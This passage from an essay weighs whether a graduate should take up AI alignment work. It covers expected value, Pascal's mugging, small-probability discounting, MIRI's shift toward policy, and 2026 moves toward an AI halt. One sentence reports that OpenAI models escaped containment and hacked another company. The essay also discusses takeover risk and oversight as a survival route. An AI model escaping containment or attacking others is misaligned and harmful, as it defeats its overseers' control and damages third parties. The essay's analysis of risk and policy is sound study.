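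Humanity must therefore have an expected future of 182 years beyond the next 100. If the yearly risk of extinction is constant, this requires a total expected lifespan of 265 years, which is less than 282 because humanity might not last the first 100 years. The arithmetic is correct, and a 265-year lifespan corresponds to a yearly extinction risk of 0.38%, or about 31% per century. On Kosonen's assumptions, anyone who thinks extinction is less likely than that should favour AI safety, even without counting on space settlement or digital minds.

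Thorstad's objection to astronomical estimates only slightly weakens this more modest one. If the risk of extinction is one in six in this and every later century, surviving this century secures an expected six centuries, or about 83 billion lives. Cutting this century's risk by one in 10 billion then saves about eight lives, which is still three times what the malaria charity achieves.

If the donor counts only the 8 billion people now alive, the same cut in risk saves an expected 0.8 lives, so the nets save more. They no longer do once she puts the risk from AI above about 0.3%, if she still believes that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of it and that the catastrophe would come within the lifetimes of people alive today. Most of the AI researchers in the surveys give a higher risk than that. For a donor who agrees with them, the comparison depends much more on what the $1 billion would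 achieve than on whether future people count.

### The probabilities still missing

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. This figure combines the probability that effort decides the outcome with the difference the money makes when it does. For example, if nine-tenths of the catastrophes would happen whatever anyone did, the $1 billion would have to prevent a tenth of the rest to prevent 1% of the total.

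Kosonen also credits the donor with a proportional share of what the whole $1 billion achieves, which is an average rather than a marginal figure. The donor's $10,000 would achieve less than that share if the best projects already had funding, and more if it let a promising project start.

The graduate needs the same two estimates for her own work. If there is a 10% probability that effort decides the outcome, she would need a one-in-10,000 chance of tipping it to prevent 10 microdooms. If that probability is only 1%, she would need a one-in-1,000 chance.

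A large V helps her choose between alignment research and work whose benefits end with the present generation, but not among alignment research, pandemic prevention and a campaign to slow AI development, because all three could reduce the risk of existential catastrophe and V multiplies the value of each. To choose among those, she has to compare how much her work in each would change that risk.

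## The objection that one person's chance is too small to count

Suppose the graduate takes the alignment job and her career prevents 10 microdooms. By the earlier arithmetic, she saves 80,000 lives in expectation, but there is a 99.999% chance that her work makes no difference to humanity's future. A critic can accept every figure in the expected-value argument and still think that nobody should give up a good career for a one in 100,000 chance of making a difference.

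The critic can also point out what happens when people multiply small chances by large stakes in other situations.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky invented the best-known example in a blog post, and Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue, according to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if he doesn't get it. In the version that Kosonen discusses, a stranger asks for a small sum and promises to use magic to give the victim a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return.

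He is almost certainly lying, but suppose the victim thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that he isn't. A thousand quadrillion days divided by a trillion is a million days, so paying him gains her about 2,700 happy years in expectation. If she decides that one in a trillion was too generous, he can promise more days. He can always name a number at which she should pay, unless the probability she assigns falls as fast as his promises grow or she puts an upper limit on how good an outcome can be.

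Handing over the money seems absurd. But she reached that choice by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value and comparing the result with the cost. The graduate does the same when she checks whether etV is greater than c.

### Ignoring very small chances

The philosopher Bradley Monton's solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, which is called probability discounting. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* explains that Monton calls it Nicolausian discounting after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714. Someone who follows this rule ignores the small chance that the stranger's magic is real and keeps her money.

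*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) reports one of Monton's arguments against relying on expected value. The usual defence of maximising expected value is that someone who takes the same favourable bet thousands of times will almost certainly do about as well as the average. But people have only one short life. A gamble with a one in 100,000 chance needs about 69,000 independent attempts before a success is more likely than not, and the graduate has one career. Wilkinson grants that this is a good reason for caution when a choice affects only the chooser's own life. But how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and some of their long shots can succeed even if the graduate's doesn't.

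Anyone who ignores small probabilities has to choose a threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because he took that to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet used similar reasoning to reach 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion but thinks people may reasonably differ, as Kosonen explains in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*.

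The table applies the three thresholds to the graduate's career and to the $10,000 donation to AI safety. Kosonen estimates that the donation has a one in 10 billion chance of averting a catastrophe.

| Threshold | Career (1 in 100,000) | Donation (1 in 10 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | Ignore | Ignore |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | Count | Ignore |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | Count | Count |

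Monton's figure therefore doesn't justify ignoring the graduate's chance. The critic needs a threshold closer to Buffon's, but his reason for it is weak. A man who has a one in 10,000 chance of dying each day has about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year. He can sensibly ignore the risk on any given day, but if he has young children he should insure his life.

Seatbelts raise the same problem. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the risk of death at about one in a million for 500 miles of driving, which is one in 500 million for a single mile. A driver who dismissed the risk at the start of every mile would never buckle up, although the lifetime risk of dying in a crash is about 1 in 100. Monton answers that a person should judge similar choices together. That works well for one driver over many years. It is much less clear whether it also works for many people who each choose once, and the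 graduate's case depends on that.

The source of a small probability may also matter. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes low objective chances, such as the odds in a fair lottery, from low credences that reflect a person's uncertainty about what the world is like. Someone could round the mugger's one in a trillion down to zero because it is a guess about whether magic exists, and still take a lottery's published odds seriously. This distinction would not settle the graduate's case, because her one in 100,000 is also largely a guess.

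### What the critic has to ignore

The simplest form of discounting is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, shows that this can't be quite right. A game might pay K dollars, where K is a random whole number between −1 and some very large number. The game is worth playing, since a player can lose at most a dollar and will almost certainly win. But each result is extremely improbable, so a player who ignored them all would have no basis for deciding whether to play. Similarly, a pandemic that kills everyone on 4 January 2055 is very unlikely, and so is one on any other date, but it would be foolish to conclude that pandemics are no threat.

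Ignoring improbable outcomes doesn't support the critic's objection anyway. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that extinction is not certain if a given person does nothing, and survival is not certain if she acts. Suppose the graduate's career would raise the chance of a good future from 5% to 5.001%. That change is small, but a good future and a catastrophe are both well above any sensible threshold for ignoring an outcome, whether or not she takes the job.

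The critic therefore has to ignore the possibility that she makes the difference. Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument and considers it the strongest of the small-probability objections to longtermism that she discusses. It applies the three cases from earlier to one person's effort instead of everyone's. If the chance that the critic's own action decides the outcome is below the threshold, she ignores that case. A donation to AI safety then counts as achieving nothing, so donating to malaria nets is better. Kosonen adds that people who work on the problem directly may have a chance above the threshold, in which case the argument doesn't apply to them.

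She also objects that this way of dividing up the possibilities is arbitrary. A catastrophe could happen in many ways, some worse than others, and it is unclear why they should all count as one case. Grouping possibilities by how good their outcomes are is less arbitrary, but then the rule can recommend an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse.

She demonstrates this with two space programmes. Without either, humanity will last another billion years. Success depends on events A, B and C, which have probabilities of 3%, 1% and 1% and cannot occur together:

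| | A (3%) | B (1%) | C (1%) | Otherwise (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 2 billion years | 5 billion | 5 billion | 1 billion |
| Programme 2 | 2 billion years | 2 billion | 5 billion | 1 billion |

Programme 1 is better than Programme 2 if B happens and equal otherwise, so it dominates. Now suppose someone ignores any outcome with a probability of 2% or less. (Kosonen chose an implausibly high threshold to keep the numbers simple.) When they compare Programme 1 with doing nothing, they ignore a 2% chance of five billion years, which leaves an expected value of about 1.03 billion years. For Programme 2 they ignore only a 1% chance of five billion years, which leaves about 1.04 billion. They therefore choose Programme 2.

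Kosonen allows that there may be some better way to divide the possibilities. She has another reply that applies even if there is.

### The asteroid

In one thought experiment, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless somebody stops it. Many defence systems could fire at it, but each has a tiny chance of success and costs a little to use.

Suppose there are 100,000 interceptors, each with its own operator and an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. If everyone fires, the chance that they all miss is (1 − 1/20,000)^100,000, or about 0.7%, so the Earth has a 99.3% chance of surviving. But 1 in 20,000 is half of Buffon's threshold, so an operator who follows Buffon treats her chance as zero. Because firing has some downside, she doesn't fire, and if all the operators reason this way, the asteroid hits.

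Operators who multiply their interceptor's chance of making the difference by the number of lives at stake would fire. If nobody else fires, one interceptor saves 400,000 of the 8 billion people alive in expectation. If everybody else fires, it matters only when the other 99,999 miss, which reduces its chance of making the difference to about 1 in 3 million. Firing it still saves about 2,700 lives in expectation.

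Kosonen concludes that people who discount small probabilities have two choices. They can tell each operator to consider the operators' combined chance, but then donors to AI safety can consider their combined chance too, and the No Difference Argument fails. Or they can tell each operator to consider only her own chance, and accept that operators who followed this rule would let the asteroid hit. She thinks neither choice defeats longtermism.

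Kosonen's reply is weaker against a threshold as high as Buffon's. Her example of a collective effort is $1 billion of spending on AI safety, which would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. Buffon would ignore a chance that small too. But Kosonen calls the figure conservative, and if the risk is 5% rather than the 0.1% she assumes, the same spending would cut it by 1 in 2,000, which is above Buffon's threshold.

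The reply also requires that the individual chances be at least partly independent. If a billion people each met the mugger and paid him, the chance that any of them would reach the Seventh Dimension would hardly be higher than if only one did, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. Similarly, if all 100,000 interceptors used the same guidance program, and it had a 1 in 20,000 chance of working, firing them all would be no better than firing one. In alignment research, the chances are partly independent. Separate teams can try separate ideas, so one may succeed where another fails, but they will all fail if no feasible amount of work can solve the problem.

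### Whose probability counts

A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Kosonen's paper, asks why anyone who judges acts by their consequences should care about the group's probability. An operator can launch one interceptor or none. The 99.3% applies if 100,000 people fire, which isn't one of her options. The commenter writes, "I don't get to choose what procedures everyone else follows."

Kosonen mentions several possible answers. A rule-consequentialist thinks people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them, and a rule of firing would do better than a rule of staying on the ground. An evidential decision theorist treats her decision to fire as evidence that other operators who think much as she does are firing too. The commenter finds evidential decision theory plausible but doubts that the correlations between similar people's choices are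 strong enough to matter, unless one counts similar agents across a vast multiverse.

A comment on *Some thoughts on fanaticism* argues that a driver who talks herself out of wearing a seatbelt today may well use the same excuse tomorrow, so she has a practical reason to consider all her trips together. But she has far less influence over what the rest of humanity does about existential risk.

The commenters seem right that an operator who cares only about the results of her own act has no direct use for the group's probability, but she doesn't need it. Multiplying her own chance by the lives at stake gives her enough reason to fire, whatever the others do. Only someone who has decided to ignore small chances has to consider the group's probability to avoid disaster. The objection therefore weakens one of Kosonen's two options without making the other more attractive, and the first commenter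 allows that ignoring small differences may be a mistake.

Derek Parfit reached a similar view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where his chapter on mistakes in moral mathematics includes the mistake of ignoring a small chance of affecting very many people. Voting is the usual example. Suppose 10 million people vote in a close election, and each has a 1 in 2 million chance of deciding it. If the better party's policies are worth $200 to each of the country's 20 million inhabitants, a vote for it is worth $2,000 in expectation. In a larger country the chance would be smaller, but more people would benefit. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that voting on these grounds would be irrational if people ought to dismiss one-in-a-million chances as Pascal's muggings.

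Another mistake Parfit identified is to judge an act only by its own effects. He argued that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that jointly do harm. Likewise, a person may have a duty to play her part in acts that jointly help people, even if her own part helps nobody. This gives an operator a reason to fire that doesn't depend on her own chance, though someone who judges each act by its own consequences will not accept it.

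Parfit also warned against exaggerating one's part in a joint effort. Suppose four people standing on a platform can lift 100 trapped miners to safety. A woman who joins three others might claim a quarter of the credit, or 25 lives. But if a fifth person is ready to take her place, and she could save ten people elsewhere on her own, she should do that instead. Giving each interceptor operator an equal share of the 99.3% credits them with about one in 100,000, which is 30 times the difference that one more interceptor makes when all the others fire. The graduate should therefore be wary of anyone who encourages her with an equal share of what the whole field might achieve.

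### Wanting to be the one who helps

If alignment research works at all, it makes the worst outcome less likely, so a person who dislikes risk to humanity has more reason to do it. People who turn down long odds like the graduate's often say they are averse to risk, but by declining the job she would avoid only the risk that her own work comes to nothing.

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that this kind of risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, which they take to be the wish that the world go as well as possible. In one example, Rio and Renzo each choose between two projects. The safe project saves two lives for certain but does a small harm, say as bad as losing a tenth of a life. The risky project has an even chance of saving four lives or none. If Rio's risky project would fail, Renzo's would succeed, and vice versa.

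Each wants to be confident of having helped, so both choose the safe project, and together they save the equivalent of 3.8 lives. If both took the risky project, they would save four for certain. They know this in advance and agree about the stakes and the odds, so they get a worse result only because each cares about his own record.

Alignment researchers could make the same mistake. Two methods might depend on opposite assumptions about how AI systems acquire goals, so that exactly one will work. If every researcher would rather be sure of a modest publication than take an even chance of wasting years, nobody will develop either method.

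Greaves and colleagues also show that the problem can arise for one person acting alone. Suppose the number of people who survive a flood depends on the toss of a coin and on what a rescuer does:

| Survivors | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Plan A | 20 | 10 |
| Plan B | 10 | 22 |

Both plans guarantee at least 10 survivors and give an even chance of at least 20, but only B gives any chance of 22. So for any number of survivors, B is at least as likely as A to reach it, and for some numbers it is more likely. This is called stochastic dominance. Neither plan dominates in the ordinary sense, because A is better on heads and B on tails, but someone who cares only about how many people survive should choose B.

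A rescuer who counts the lives she herself saves sees the plans differently. Compared with doing nothing, A saves 10 people whichever way the coin lands, while B saves either nobody or 22. If she is averse enough to the risk of saving nobody, she will choose A.

Greaves and colleagues do not go as far as calling such preferences immoral. They suggest that people may want their own lives to be meaningful, and the graduate can reasonably take that into account when she chooses a job. But this desire gives her no reason to think that the other job would do more good. They add that ignoring tiny probabilities of making a difference oneself leads to very similar problems.

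### How far to follow the numbers

The graduate can reject the critic's rule, but she may then worry that she has to pay the mugger. Some philosophers think she should accept such reasoning. Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, there is some finite good so large that having that probability of getting it is better than the sure good. He considers a choice between spending $2,000 on nets that will certainly save a life and spending it on research that has an almost infinitesimal chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the far future. He admits that his intuition favours the nets, but he doesn't trust it, citing a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

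Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show why fanaticism is hard to avoid. A dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her 10 years, but only with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

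| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 9,206 | 10^9,206 | Just under 1 in 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them she has given up a guaranteed year of life for almost nothing, and she dies shortly afterwards.

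Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory has one of three unattractive implications. On a reckless theory, one should make every swap. On a timid theory, one should stop somewhere, even though the next ticket is vastly better and almost as likely to work. Someone who follows Buffon, for example, would refuse swap 9,206, turning down ten times as many years to avoid losing a thousandth of her chance. The third option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. That means rejecting the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

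Wilkinson concedes that a person might reasonably stop somewhere in a sequence like this, so he adds other arguments. He argues that if someone rejects fanaticism, her ranking of two gambles can depend on events that neither gamble could affect, including how well life went in ancient Egypt. Recklessness also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that under a reckless theory, any chance of an infinite reward, however small, is better than any guaranteed finite good, as in Pascal's original wager.

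Tarsney argues against anti-fanaticism, the view that rationality forbids giving up a sure good for a tiny enough chance of a better one. He proves that this view, when applied to small shifts in probability as well as to small probabilities, conflicts with three modest principles: preferences should not run in a circle, a person should respect a weak form of dominance, and any outcome could be better or worse. But his case that rationality requires fanaticism, meaning a preference for the long shot, needs more controversial premises. He therefore suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should hold that rationality demands neither preference, and that a person may have no settled preference between the sure good and the long shot.

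The graduate doesn't have to settle this dispute, because Tarsney also shows that some well-known ways of refusing the mugger don't rule out work like hers. One is to put an upper limit on value. Suppose a catastrophe counts as 0 and the best possible future as 1. The mugger can no longer win by promising larger and larger rewards, since no reward is worth more than 1. But raising the chance of the best future from 5% to 5.001% is still worth 0.00001 on that scale, and she can compare this with what she would give up. Another is to ignore the very best and very worst possibilities when they are improbable enough. She could then ignore the mugger's claim about the Seventh Dimension, but not a catastrophe she thinks has a substantial chance of happening.

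### A small share of a large chance

Yudkowsky thinks people should not defend work on existential risk by multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts. In the comments on *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse*, a reader asked whether this ruled out giving $100 to MIRI, since such a small gift could hardly affect its chance of success. Yudkowsky replied that it did not, because when a large effort either succeeds or fails, each additional dollar can only account for a tiny slice of the probability. He said the donation would be a Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good future had a tiny probability and people used the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of whether to put the money elsewhere.

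If 100,000 operators each launch an independent interceptor, each operator has a small share of a 99.3% chance of success. If all the interceptors use the same doubtful guidance program, each operator has a small share of a 1 in 20,000 chance, and recruiting more operators won't help. To find out which case is closer to her own, the graduate has to ask how much difference all feasible alignment work could make together.

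She can't tell from her 5% forecast how much she could add, because both of the people described earlier share that forecast. One of them thinks a much larger effort would probably succeed, so that person would be contributing a small share of a sizeable chance. The same is true of anyone who agrees with Hubinger that alignment may be as hard as the Apollo programme, since Apollo succeeded with enough people and money. The other sees no middle case, and on that view even the whole field has no chance of changing the outcome. Someone who is almost certain that current strategies will be enough, as Garriga-Alonso expects, is in much the same position.

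MIRI's researchers put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't act aggressively. That still leaves up to a 10% chance of survival without such action, and perhaps more with it. But much of that chance may depend on governments halting development rather than on researchers solving alignment in time. Someone who shares their view could therefore believe that humanity has a sizeable chance of surviving and that alignment research contributes very little to it.

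As a rough guide, Yudkowsky is usually willing to ignore a one-off probability of 0.1%. He considers 10% much too high to ignore in a major strategic decision, though he would be uncomfortable building his life around it. If the graduate thinks there is a 5% chance that alignment research as a whole will make the difference, she is between those figures and has no reason to think of herself as the mugger's victim. If she puts the chance at one in a million, the number of lives at stake is a poor reason to take the job, since other work that could save the same lives may have a better chance.

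## The case for other work if alignment is unlikely to be solved in time

Some people who expect alignment research to fail argue that the less likely anyone is to make very capable AI systems safe, the stronger the reason to delay or prevent them. An engineer would face a similar choice if she learned that an old bridge would collapse under a convoy of heavy lorries next week unless her crew strengthened it first. If the crew will almost certainly finish in time, closing the road would hold up traffic for little benefit. If the crew has only a 5% chance of finishing, she should try to get the road closed.

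In *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, Harth imagines a researcher who is more than 99% sure that the approach he knows best will fail, but still recommends that everyone keep working on it and ignore other approaches. Harth argues that below some chance of success, people should look elsewhere, and asks MIRI what that threshold is. Harth's alternatives are persuading much of the AI field to work on safety, searching for a simple specification of value, and getting countries to cooperate on building many narrow AI systems instead of a general one.

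One reader replied that MIRI had considered a ban on AI research and thought it hopeless, since governments hadn't even banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. But few people worried about AI had worked on banning gain-of-function research. As another comment points out, getting that ban could have been 20 times easier than solving alignment and still have failed for lack of effort.

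*What would we do if alignment were futile?* (2021) considers two responses: speeding up research and delaying AI. Its author no longer endorses the post, which predates ChatGPT. The author supposes, using admittedly invented figures, that the world spends $100 million a year on alignment and that progress grows with the square root of spending. Twenty times the money would then make progress about 4.5 times as fast, so researchers could do 22 years' work in five. The suggestions for delay range from tighter American export controls to sanctions and military action against countries that break agreed limits. Since most of these measures would be costly or destructive, the author wanted people to find out first whether alignment really was unachievable.

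### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive AI. Each has its own obstacle and calls for different work.

| How humanity survives | Main obstacle | Work that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: the science is too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI | Money and talent keep producing progress | Little, beyond reducing lesser harms |
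| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | Each developer gains by continuing, while everyone shares the risk | Winning and enforcing a ban |
| Alignment: powerful systems have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity | People and AI systems compete for resources and control | Alignment research, and treating AI systems as partners |
| Oversight: people detect and disable dangerous systems | Small risks of failure add up over thousands of years | Tools for monitoring and shutting down AI systems |

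The graduate's research job could serve the last two, and her campaign would serve the second.

Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the more plausible routes to a ban. They imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Development continues because the city survives, and in 2040 a more capable system destroys humanity. Preventing an accident can therefore also prevent a ban that might have averted a worse one. They suggest that campaigners prepare to use accidents and near misses to argue for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since an accident does harm and may not lead to a ban. Even great harm may not be enough, as cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal.

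They also use the four stories to estimate the risk. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, but it rises to 0.9⁴, or about 66%, if each has only a 10% chance.

In this model, pessimism about alignment strengthens the case for a ban, but further pessimism adds little once alignment is already unlikely. If every story has a 50% chance, raising the chance of a ban by one percentage point cuts the total risk by 0.125 percentage points. If alignment has only a 5% chance, the cut is 0.24 points, nearly twice as much. Lowering alignment's chance further, from 5% to 1%, makes campaigning for a ban only about 4% more valuable.

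Raising the chance of solving alignment by one percentage point cuts the risk by 0.125 percentage points in all of these cases. Low odds of success therefore count against alignment research only if they also mean that a researcher can raise those odds by less.

### How MIRI changed course

Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He changed his mind, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. In 2017 it began a new push on engineering-heavy research. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now its president, wrote that this push had "largely failed".

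MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI prioritized policy and public communication in 2023 because its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. They had also gained some hope in governments, because officials and the public had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. They had previously thought an enforceable international agreement so difficult that alignment research was the better bet, despite its slow progress.

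Bourgon still considered policy work "very unlikely to save us", but he chose it because every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. No fixed threshold can therefore answer Harth's question. A plan with a 1% chance of success is a good choice if the alternatives have a 0.1% chance, but not if one of them has a 20% chance.

Later statements were blunter. MIRI (2024) said that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* quotes this passage and adds that the situation is not hopeless, because people can still prevent superintelligence from being built. MIRI's governance team has worked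 on how to do this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. According to a dissenting footnote to Bourgon's update, MIRI is better suited to research than to public campaigning in the medium to long term, and it could use research to persuade regulators and AI companies. A commenter feared that MIRI would gain little political influence while discouraging people from doing technical work. MIRI has kept a small amount of alignment research going.

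Michael Dickens, who surveyed AI safety work for Rethink Priorities, supports a pause although he is less pessimistic than MIRI. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, he puts the chance of doom at around 50% and says no plan looks feasible to him, including a pause. He considers pause advocacy the least bad option but admits he has no strong argument for ranking it above the others.

Dickens argues in *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps* (2025) that researchers know enough about alignment to see that they are nowhere close to solving it, while it is less clear how much work good regulation would take. Regulation is popular with the American public, and a California safety bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature before the governor vetoed it. Dickens takes seriously the worry that advocacy could backfire, but he found evidence that peaceful protests tend to increase public support.

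His comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a task that is an unknown distance from completion isn't necessarily easier than one known to be far from finished. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (2026) contrasts AI development with the Apollo programme and estimates that capabilities research gets about 100 times as much investment as alignment. That imbalance might mean that companies won't solve the problem in time, but it could also make more alignment research unusually valuable.

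### Dividing people between approaches

Even if a campaign for a halt is more promising than alignment research, it doesn't follow that everyone should join it. Suppose 100 people can work on either. If they all campaigned, they would have a 3% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and if they all did research, a 1% chance. Suppose also that the chance of success in each area grows with the square root of the number of people working in it. Because the chances are small, we can add them.

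| Campaigners | Researchers | Total chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.00% |
| 90 | 10 | 3.16% |
| 50 | 50 | 2.83% |
| 0 | 100 | 1.00% |

The best division is 90 campaigners and 10 researchers. If all 100 people campaign, the last one adds only 0.015 percentage points, because 99 others are already campaigning. The same person would add 0.1 points as the first researcher, more than six times as much. People should keep moving from campaigning to research until the last person in each area adds the same amount, which happens here when ten have moved.

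The share of people who should work on the less promising approach depends on how quickly returns fall as more people join. Dickens suggests that the value of extra money may be inversely proportional to the amount already invested. If the same were true of people, and an extra campaigner added three times as much as an extra researcher when the two areas were equally staffed, the best split would be 75% campaigners and 25% researchers. If returns didn't fall at all, it would be best for everyone to campaign.

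Dickens uses this kind of reasoning to argue that advocacy needs more support. He cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that there are three times as many AI governance researchers as governance advocates. The summary of his report adds a quick estimate that efforts to get safety measures adopted receive less than a tenth of the funding that research does. By the inverse rule, an extra dollar for those efforts would do more than ten times as much good as one for research if the two areas are otherwise equally promising. If advocacy is only a twentieth as promising, the dollar would still do more good in research.

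People also differ in what they do well. Suppose Ana would add 6 units of progress by doing research or 4 by campaigning, while Ben would add 1 by doing research or 3 by campaigning. Ana is better at both, but together they add 9 units if she does the research and he campaigns, and only 5 if they swap. Harth acknowledged that, for this reason, MIRI might be right to continue with alignment, but thought it should in that case have told everyone else to try something different.

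The graduate can apply the same rule to pandemic prevention. Dickens reports that people who study existential risk broadly agree that AI poses 10 to 100 times as much risk as everything else combined. If they are right, then to prevent as many microdooms through pandemic work as through AI work, she would have to remove at least 10 times as large a share of the risk. She might manage that if pandemic work were much easier or far fewer people were doing it.

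### The prospects for a halt

A person who rejects alignment research because it has only a 5% chance of success should judge efforts to halt AI development just as strictly. *Thoughts on AI pause* (Vinding, 2024) makes this point, noting that someone can think a pause is desirable and still doubt that campaigning for one will work, or think that something else would do more good.

Support for slowing AI development grew quickly in 2026. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government for a way to slow AI if necessary, as Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. That month OpenAI also disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked another company, the kind of near miss that Cappelen and colleagues thought might lead to a ban. In September Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google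 DeepMind backed him.

AI companies still have strong reasons not to slow down. *Gambling with our lives* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, feared breaking competition law if they agreed to slow down together, and faced competition from Chinese models. The US government could remove the legal obstacle and bind all American companies at once. But President Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax, as The Week reports in *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, and the agreement that technology executives signed with him in September relied mainly on self-regulation.

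In November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Congress may be more willing to act. Dickens predicted in 2025 that it could become friendlier to regulation after the 2026 elections, and Democrats then won both houses. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature.

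International efforts have produced promises and deadlines, but no halt:

- On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.
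- On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Xinhua reports in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).
- On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027.

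Burnham's compact would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and public benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The article's list of safeguards does not include a halt. Timing is also a problem because Christiano sees a high risk of takeover within three years, which would leave about two years after the summit to turn a compact into rules that countries enforce. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the summit to act.

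Suppose there is a 20% chance that the US government agrees to a halt in time, a 40% chance that China joins if it does, and a 50% chance that they can then enforce it. The chance of an effective halt is 4%, slightly below the graduate's 5% for alignment. These figures are only illustrative, and others would choose different ones. MIRI's researchers, for instance, might put the 40% higher, because MIRI has collected Chinese statements since 2017 that it considers evidence of willingness to engage on global AI governance. But anyone who recommends the campaign for a halt because alignment is unlikely to succeed should be able to explain why a halt is more likely.

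The events of 2026 give some reason to hope that a campaigner could make a difference to these chances. Politicians and executives changed their positions within months, and now that negotiations are under way, a well-prepared proposal may have more influence than it would have had in 2023. Many more people are also trying to influence those negotiations now.

### What people would do with the extra time

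A campaign can be useful without winning a permanent ban. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could substantially reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. The benefit of a delay therefore depends partly on how much alignment research people do during it.

Suppose researchers have a 2% chance of solving alignment in any given year, and doubling their effort would raise it to 4%. Suppose also that dangerous systems will arrive in three years, or in ten if governments delay them.

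| Chance per year | Solved within 3 years | Solved within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.9% | 18.3% |
| 4% | 11.5% | 33.5% |

Doubling the research effort raises the chance of solving alignment in time by 5.6 percentage points if there are three years left, and by 15.2 if there are ten. Delaying the deadline from three years to ten adds 12.4 points at the present rate of research and 22 at the doubled rate. Each kind of work makes the other more valuable, so a successful campaign for delay would give the graduate more reason to do research.

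Technical work can also help to win a delay. When Burnham warned Parliament, he relied on a letter from the UK AI Security Institute, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). A politician can make that case much more easily with the support of researchers who have tested the techniques.

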